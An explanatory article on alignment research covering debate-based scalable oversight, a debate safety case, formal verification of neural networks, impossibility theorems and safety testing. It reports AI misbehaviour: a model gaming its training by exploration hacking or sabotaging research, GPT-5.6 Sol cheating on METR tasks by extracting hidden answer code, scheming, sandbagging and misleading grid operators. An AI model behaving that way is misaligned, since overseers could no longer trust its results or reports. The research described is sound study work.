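In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, which trains two copies of a model to argue for different answers to a question. The copies take turns making short statements, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward. The researchers hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to reward the right behaviour in systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

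Irving and colleagues illustrated the idea with handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of an image. With pixels chosen at random, it identified 59 percent of the digits. Two debaters then saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 89 percent, because a lying debater had trouble finding pixels that fitted the wrong digit.

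Their main theorem is that a judge who can do only polynomial-time calculations can decide every question in *PSPACE* by judging such a game, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes.

One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with 40 moves and 20 options at each. A computer can work this out by trying all 20^40 (about 10^52) lines of play, storing only one line at a time. In a debate over the same question, the debater who answers yes plays first and the other plays second. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater playing first will win. The judge sees one line of play and needs to know only the rules.

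A later version adds cross-examination, in which a debater can expose inconsistent answers by questioning a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that perfect debaters could then settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But no computer can play such games perfectly, so neither theorem shows what debate would achieve between systems that people could build.

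### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which pairs of people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes found several ways for a liar to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but she got stuck on one. The liar would give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere, so the judge saw a plausible argument that nobody had refuted.

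Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. A mathematical example shows that they don't depend on human weakness. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains none. Only one of these claims is false. Her opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't find its factors. But to say which claim is false, he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do. If he challenges a range at random, he almost certainly picks a true claim and loses.

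Here he could win by showing the judge the fast test, but many questions may have no such shortcut. UK AISI describes the general problem as a dishonest debater being able to produce in polynomial time an argument that takes exponential time to refute.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered part of this with *doubly-efficient debate*. It covers questions that someone could settle by following a step-by-step procedure of manageable length, where some steps require a person's judgement. One debater writes out all the steps. The other follows the same procedure and names the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. Both the judge and the honest debater can therefore work efficiently, even against a dishonest debater with far more computing power. The million ranges are no longer a problem, because the honest debater couldn't carry out a procedure that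 required checking them all.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 theorem also assumes stability. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most K × δ. The debate requires more work as K grows. The bigger restriction is that the theorem requires a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer. A capable model may have learned something from experience, as a doctor learns to recognise an illness at a glance, without being able to write down steps that lead to it.

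In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to relax that restriction by giving the two sides different jobs. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

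Bob no longer has to find the flaw when Alice lists her million ranges. He knows that one of her claims is false but not which, so he can give each a probability slightly below 1, and these small doubts add up to a large doubt about her conclusion. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so on average she can't gain by disputing his probabilities.

The same tactic would work against an honest Alice whose argument was a long chain. Suppose her conclusion requires 1,000 independent subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.99 percent. The conclusion's probability is then about 90 percent. If he lowers each estimate by one percentage point, it falls to about 1 in 25,000, and Alice can hardly prove that any one estimate is a point too low. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence is less sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the conclusion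 needs only six of eleven independent pieces to hold, and each has a probability of 80 percent, the conclusion's probability is 98.8 percent. Lowering each estimate by a percentage point reduces it only to 98.5 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. They proved that an honest prover who has one stable way of dividing the problem into solvable parts can always beat a dishonest estimator. With effort comparable to the prover's, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. In their example, Alice has written some code and claims that it works. She must give Bob enough tests that together make her claim likely, though no single test has to convince him.

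If a question has no stable argument, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, someone who misreads the question at the start gets everything after it wrong. The proof that a good estimator exists also uses an algorithm that takes exponential time, so it doesn't provide a practical way to find one. A year after the paper appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, which he thinks threaten every form of scalable oversight.

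### Debates between people and between models

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 percent to 76 percent.

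This advantage comes partly from the quotations, since a debater can show the judge a passage that settles the matter. Buhl and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 2024 and found that the benefit hadn't carried over to cases where the judge had the same, or nearly the same, information as the debaters. That is a problem for the original plan, because a person supervising a much more capable system may be able to read everything it has read and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

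Current models also can't debate for long enough to test the plan fully. Irving said in the 2026 interview that models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He doesn't expect superintelligent systems to have this weakness, so he takes the short debates as weak evidence about them. Obfuscated arguments require debaters who can sustain a long argument, so their absence from today's experiments would also be weak evidence that stronger systems will avoid them.

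### A safety case with holes in it

Buhl, Pfau, Irving and Benjamin Hilton, all at the AI Security Institute, used debate to try out a way of finding research problems. They sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer would need one before relying on the system. Wherever the sketch needed evidence that nobody has, they had found a research problem. Simon's architect also divided her task into parts, but the sketch has the advantage of stating what the parts must show together.

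The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Then everything is reset. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The developers train it by debate and have to defend four claims.

Anyone relying on debate must first show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. It isn't known whether ordinary training can do this. A model might also avoid trying a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Nobody can yet guarantee that this hasn't happened. One suggested check is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the frozen debater's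 reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't leaving good moves untried.

Buhl and colleagues think this is a better problem than the one it replaces. Researchers would have to define scheming to rule it out directly, but they can rule out exploration hacking just by showing that a model isn't passing up large rewards in a game with clear rules. This makes the problem more precise, but the added precision is useful only if the game rewards the right thing.

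The next claim is that at equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Nobody can check the answers directly, because people use debate for questions they can't answer themselves. The sketch compares the system with an imaginary computation M, which would expand every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every branch. M would take far too long to run, so the developers have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are mostly true.

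M could be wrong for several reasons. A researcher's sense of which experiments are promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. A dishonest debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. People also make systematic errors, which don't cancel out over many judgements. And the sketch doesn't provide the evidence for stability.

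The developers' third claim is that the system won't become less honest in use. They plan to keep debating its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. A few errors will get through before each round of retraining, so this works only where a few errors can't do much damage. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most roughly

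ρk√T + ρε′T.

Averaged over all decisions, the part that comes from delayed retraining shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the part that comes from imperfect training stays at ρε′ per decision. This may be acceptable if ρ is the loss of a day's computing, but not if it is a catastrophe.

The last claim is therefore that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible. If it takes 10,000 actions and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong, the developers should expect about ten bad actions, so the setting is safe only if sabotage requires many more than ten. They would also accept a paper only if it passed several separate debates. But a paper that exploits a blind spot shared by all the judges would pass every time. A paper could also mislead readers without containing a false statement, or play a small part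 in a plan spread over many runs.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also wouldn't cover the systems people fear most, which could do enormous harm with a single action. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper, argues that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but departed from their practice. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most, because it covers how to train the system and supervise it in use. But it still has researchers start with a favoured technique and ask what would make it safe, which could lead them to overlook dangers the technique doesn't address.

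### Crisp problems and vague ones

The sketch and the theorems behind it have produced some problems that a mathematician could start on immediately. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, the size of the estimator depends on how many levels the argument has, how many subclaims each level has, how stable the argument is and how much error people will accept. AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of these factors or prove that it is unavoidable. It also suspects that finding the estimator requires exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Specialists would agree on what counts as an answer to either question.

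Other problems on the list still lack a definition. A stable argument depends on independent pieces of evidence, but an AI system could offer ten studies that all rely on the same faulty data set. AISI asks how to tell in practice whether evidence is independent, and suspects that the right notion of independence varies by subject. No answer could be judged right or wrong until someone defines that notion.

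The sketch defines "honest" as giving correct answers, so a weather forecaster who sincerely predicts sunshine is dishonest if it rains. In AISI's view, a correct system must be honest, though an honest system can still be mistaken. The distinction matters in practice because many questions have no answer that anyone can establish. The present theorems guarantee nothing for those questions, but people would still want the system's best guess.

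AISI offers a first attempt at a definition. Roughly, a system is honest if no small circuit that can use the debaters' abilities could distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Its only errors would then be ones it had no easy way of recognising. This is close to what Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted from a reporter, and it avoids having to define knowledge. But the definition is only a guess. It would count a system that was wrong about the diamond as honest if recognising the error took a large circuit, even if the predictor contained such a circuit.

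Gaps like these explain why UK AISI admits that many of its open problems aren't ready for anyone to work on. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises UK AISI's funding programme, says on the institute's website that a great deal of research is still needed to make alignment's objectives concrete. The institute's list therefore includes some problems that researchers must formulate before they can solve them.

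### What the money has paid for

The institute launched that programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. New backers brought the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

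The projects cover much more than debate. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. A Stanford group is testing a training procedure designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities, which might make the results of training easier to predict.

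It is too early to judge these projects by their results. The institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, though other academic grants should follow.

Some of the people behind the agenda have also left. In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others founded a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, to work on the theory of alignment on a larger scale. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to spend much of the grant on AI systems that do research, because machines can check proofs.

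The founders acknowledge that the theory still has far to go. The sketch relies on an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that training will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. Resolution says that such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to assume certain things about training and try to make real training resemble those assumptions, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks. It adds that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, even if they exist in theory.

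### Does the claim have to be formal already?

Aaronson complained that theorems about weak checkers and powerful provers all start from a claim already written in mathematics. The 2018 theorem seems to have this fault. Whether a player can force a win in a board game is a formal question, but whether a research plan is wise isn't.

Defenders of debate can reply that the formal object is a procedure that may consult people. In doubly-efficient debate, a step can be "ask a person whether this paragraph supports that conclusion". The theorem treats the person as a black box that returns answers, so nobody has to define "supports". The debaters then have to settle what the whole procedure would output, which is an exact question even though the procedure asks people questions in ordinary language.

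This is a good reply to the charge that debate can handle only mathematics. But part of the problem remains informal, namely the assumption that the procedure's output is what people wanted to know. If the judges share a prejudice, debate will reproduce it. The sketch avoids some of this trouble by excluding questions that involve value judgements, including some that Aaronson's "nice" would raise.

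In a comment on UK AISI's published agenda, a researcher on Irving's team has suggested a weaker assumption about the judges, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions they might face. The debate should then detect whether an adversary could reverse the result by choosing which answers are wrong, and report uncertainty if so. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 equally likely questions, people answer 700 of them in its favour, and a majority decides. If ε is 1 percent, at most 10 answers are wrong, which is too few to reverse the conclusion. If the conclusion instead depends on one answer, a single error could reverse it, so the system should report uncertainty.

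Someone still has to choose ε, and people who share a blind spot would struggle to estimate its size. In the vault example, the judges would all watch the same video and agree that the diamond was there. A debater could correct them only by pointing out something they could check, such as the edge of the screen.

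## Proof of safety: what can be specified and what can be verified

Debate offers at best a guarantee that wrong answers become rare after enough training. Engineers sometimes want a stronger guarantee, a proof that a system meets an exact requirement for every input in some range. Such proofs already exist for certain neural networks.

### A collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together fit in 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, its heading ψ relative to the unmanned aircraft's, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of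 conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest score marks the best one.

Engineers had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every input to a network that accepts continuous values. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved some properties for whole ranges of inputs. One is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". With distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is that whenever

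1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_other ≥ 960,

the scores y satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

The solver looks for a counterexample, an input in this range for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Every hidden unit in these networks uses ReLU, so it either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the solver chooses one of these two cases for each unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve them or show that they have no solution. But each network has 300 hidden units, which allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

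Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of ReLU cases. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs them one at a time. It considers a unit's two cases separately only after repairing that unit five times. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

Suppose, for example, that a tiny network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the claim is that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver searches for a counterexample, which would be an x in that range with an output above 1. If x is 0 or more, the output is x, so x would have to be above 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, so x would have to be below −1. Both are outside the allowed range, so no counterexample exists and the claim is proved.

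Katz and colleagues verified the property about approaching aircraft in all 42 networks they tested it on, using about eight hours of computing in total. Checking whether a network satisfies a property is as well defined a problem as factoring, but the researchers still had to decide whether they had written the right properties. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. A violation of a different property revealed a real error, which they planned to fix by retraining.

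Even the property Katz and colleagues proved covers little of what a passenger in the other aircraft would mean by safety. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out one gross error in the advice, but Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

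### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers compare such tools in an annual contest. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each of which has about 13,000 weights. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by finding either a proof or a counterexample. It also proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

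A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Many of the contest's properties require an image classifier to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one, which is easier to prove when the permitted change is small or affects few pixels. The contest's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that tools could handle them, and the two networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, the tools found many counterexamples but no proofs.

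Verification tools can be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not quite strict proofs. In 2026 the competition organisers penalised the winner for one answer and another tool for 94, because the answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to support any claim that no counterexample exists with a proof that a separate program can check. That would be a good safeguard, especially as the runner-up's developers built their tool in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant.

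Even with faster tools, language models would be hard to prove safe, because nobody knows how to define exactly the set of requests that would help a terrorist, or the set of harmless replies. For images, by contrast, a condition such as "no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range" defines a set exactly.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of assurance from networks to their effects on the world. David Dalrymple is the researcher known as davidad, whose list of alignment problems the Shallow Review adapted. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the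 system meets the specification according to the model. One form of guarantee is

P(the system violates S, according to M) ≤ ε,

where S is the specification and M the model. For a program that controls a power grid, M might describe demand, weather and equipment failures, and S might require the voltage to stay within certain limits for a year.

The verifier's task is well defined. Once someone has written M, S and the system in a formal language, a short program can check a proposed proof. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the program that searches for it doesn't have to be trustworthy. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's 2026 thesis, gives the example of a *certificate*, a mathematical object that implies the desired property and is much easier to check than to find. For instance, the certificate might be a function that measures how far a machine is from its target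 state. If the function provably falls at every step, the machine can't drift away from that state.

A formally written specification is also well defined, but it may not be faithful. The world model is the least satisfactory of the three. Its terms can be exact, but Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. No test can confirm that it covers them all, although an observation can show that it missed one.

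### Specifying "no harm"

Specifications for a grid or an aircraft can set physical limits. A more general system would need a specification of harm itself. Ammann suggests one that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson made this kind of comparison exact. They measured the harm an action does to a person by

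max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U(action) is how well she fares and U(default) is how well she would have fared, in the same circumstances, under some default action.

Suppose half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment B cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but only B kills people who would have lived without treatment. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, those people make up 10 percent of all patients.

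A clinical trial that records only survival can't determine how many patients a treatment harms. If 50 percent of patients survive without the treatment and 80 percent survive with it, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. Narrowing that range requires a model of what would have happened to the same patient otherwise, because nobody can observe a patient both with and without treatment. A specification that allows harm to at most 5 percent of patients therefore has an exact meaning, but checking it depends on assumptions that the trial can't test.

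The choice of default causes more trouble. If the default is to do nothing, an autopilot that does nothing causes no harm by this definition, even if the aircraft flies into a mountain. If the default is what a competent pilot would do, someone has to define competence. The definition also implies that an agent does no harm by leaking a patient's records an hour before another agent would have leaked them, as long as the hour makes no difference to her.

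Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern addressed the last case in 2022 by asking whether an action actually caused an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. The first agent did cause the leak, so it can count as having done harm. But anyone using this definition must still supply the default level, a causal model and a utility function. In medicine, standards of care can guide the choice of default. A general assistant would need defaults for every kind of situation it might affect, and choosing them would require answering many of the moral questions that the definition was meant to settle.

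### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several theorems seem to show that verification can't work even with a perfect specification. In the oldest, from 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This applies to harm because, for any harmless program P, we can write another program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when P stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether any harmless program stops, which Turing's argument rules out.

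Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this construction to superintelligence in 2021. They considered a containment algorithm that would predict whether a system was going to harm people and halt it if so. They proved that no such algorithm can exist if the system can run any program, with no limit on memory, and the algorithm must always answer correctly. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle, though the calculation could take impractically long. More importantly, a containment algorithm doesn't have to answer every question. It could block every program that it can't prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of algorithm, though it would block many harmless programs too.

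Other results concern how long verification takes. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Their proof builds logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such conditions, so a fast method for every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind. The theorem says nothing about how hard a particular network is, and in the same paper the researchers proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

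Großmann uses more recent results of this kind in his case against solving alignment. Agarwal (2026) found that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for ordinary feed-forward networks and undecidable for designs that can run any program. Yao (2025) described settings in which verifying a strict safety requirement for a policy is coNP-complete, the corresponding class for problems in which a counterexample is easy to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed that verifying even simple properties can require exponential memory for an idealised transformer whose attention always picks out a single position. Großmann acknowledges that these results are about the worst case.

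In a position paper on the "RLHF trilemma", Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a claim about training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They say that no such method can be representative of diverse human values, robust and computationally practicable all at once. They call a policy π ε-representative if

|E[V_h(π)] − V̂(π)| ≤ ε,

where V_h(π) is the policy's value to person h, E averages over the population, and V̂(π) is the learned estimate. But this condition requires only that the estimate of the average be accurate. A policy that everyone hates would pass if the estimate correctly reported that everyone hates it. So would one that pleases nine people out of ten and ruins the tenth.

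Sahoo and colleagues claim that the work required grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^15 possible contexts. A method would have to do that much work if it had to learn about each context separately, but people's judgements often carry over from one context to similar ones. Sahoo and colleagues recommend looking for methods that use such structure.

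Nayebi, who devised the ranked safety scores described earlier, proved a different lower bound in 2025. He modelled alignment as N people and AI systems trying to approximately agree on M objectives. In the worst case, the amount they have to communicate becomes unmanageable as N or M grows, however intelligent they are. The bound applies to agreement on every objective, so agreeing on a few important ones may still be possible.

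The evidence for these limits varies in quality. Katz's paper appeared at a refereed conference and Alfonseca's in a refereed journal. The papers by Agarwal, Yao, Sahoo and Großmann appear not to have had full peer review, so their newer claims deserve more caution.

### Choosing systems that can be checked

Most of these theorems concern a procedure that must work for every system of some kind, but designers can choose which system to build. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a programmer from proving that her own sorting program works, because she can write it in a way that makes the proof easy.

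People already train some neural networks with verification in mind. One problem set in the 2026 contest concerned a controller for a small flying robot. Its developers had trained it together with a function meant to certify its stability, and two tools settled all 80 problems. Another set used image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. The organisers had deliberately included hard problems in this set, and the best tool settled 38 of the 60.

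This reply refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it doesn't show that verifiable systems can do the work people want from AI. The robot's controller and its certificate involve only a few hundred weights. Nobody has built a general assistant this way, and a company that tried might have to compete with others that didn't accept the restriction. Checking from outside may also fail for some systems. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A designer would have to avoid such models, and that requires some control over what training produces.

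### A proof about a model of the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that its proofs apply only to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of how AI behaves in the physical world, over short periods. Suppose a proof about a power grid assumes that at most two lines fail at once. If a storm brings down three, the proof is still valid, but there may be a blackout.

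The gap could be more dangerous when a capable system searches for plans that satisfy the proof. If the model leaves out the grid's human operators, a plan that misleads them can look safe. The system would then be exploiting an error in the model, much as a cleaning robot exploits an error in its reward. For an assistant that talks to people, the model would have to include a good deal of psychology, because the assistant's effects include how people respond to what it tells them.

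Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Where possible, it should also *overapproximate*, or allow for more than is likely to happen. For example, a model of a power grid needn't predict which lines will fail if it allows any three to fail. A proof would then cover every such combination. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare new observations with the model while the system is running and warn people of any mismatch.

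This is a convincing answer for systems with known physical limits and few ways to affect the world. It is less convincing for systems that can persuade people. A model of human behavior that allowed people to respond in any way would include disastrous responses to almost any sentence, so no one could prove that an assistant could safely speak. Any narrower model would depend on a theory of how people behave. A monitor helps if there is time to act on its warning, but not after an irreversible mistake.

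### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest attempt to build these tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The first part of the programme would develop languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second would train AI systems to help build models and find proofs, and ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to do this. The third would test the results on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials.

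Late in 2025 ARIA dropped the plan for the nonprofit and turned to the languages and software. It later made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the changes. Frontier AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million went into tools. Timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

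The new thesis still includes research on modelling physical systems, but it concentrates on helping AI systems produce software, hardware designs and controllers that come with proofs. This is a more modest aim than putting a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world, and a better defined one. The behaviour of a piece of code depends mostly on the code and the machine that runs it, so a model of its surroundings can often be small. A verified program could remove a flaw that a human or AI attacker would otherwise use. Verifying the program wouldn't establish what the AI system that wrote it would do elsewhere.

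Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine themselves. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and show people surprising cases that a specification allows. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

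## Cheating and scheming: how tests define what they measure

Nobody can yet write a formal specification for a general assistant, so most safety work on today's models relies on tests. Researchers put a model in a set of situations, decide which behaviour to count and report how often it occurs. This turns a vague worry into a number, but the number can change enormously depending on how they define that behaviour.

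### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It recorded how consistently the model finished each one and calculated the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

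METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Unlike the mathematical definition of reward hacking, METR's definition doesn't need a true reward function, but someone has to judge what the task allowed.

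METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 67 percent if the tester drops those runs and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs therefore place a 16-hour task beyond the model's horizon under METR's rule and within it under the other two.

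Each rule depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so this rule may underestimate the model. Dropping the runs assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but the model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding flaws in a test as skill at the task itself.

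METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. They depend on how much cheating METR detected and how it scored those attempts. The highest figure is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably, and dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

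### Acts that stand in for a hidden goal

A tester who knows the rules of a task can often see that a model has broken them. Scheming is harder to test for because its definition includes a motive. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers before release, published a joint study of scheming. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. It lists three things that make this possible: the system has goals its developer didn't intend, pursues them consistently across many situations, and knows enough about its own situation to act on that knowledge. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

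Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so the researchers counted *covert actions*, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Examples include lying, sabotaging useful work and deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

This proxy leaves out the goal, so it counts a model that falsely claims to have finished a task, even if the model has no lasting aim, and misses one that has a hidden goal but has had no reason to act on it yet. The word "deliberately" also still refers to something like a state of mind, which the researchers judged largely from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

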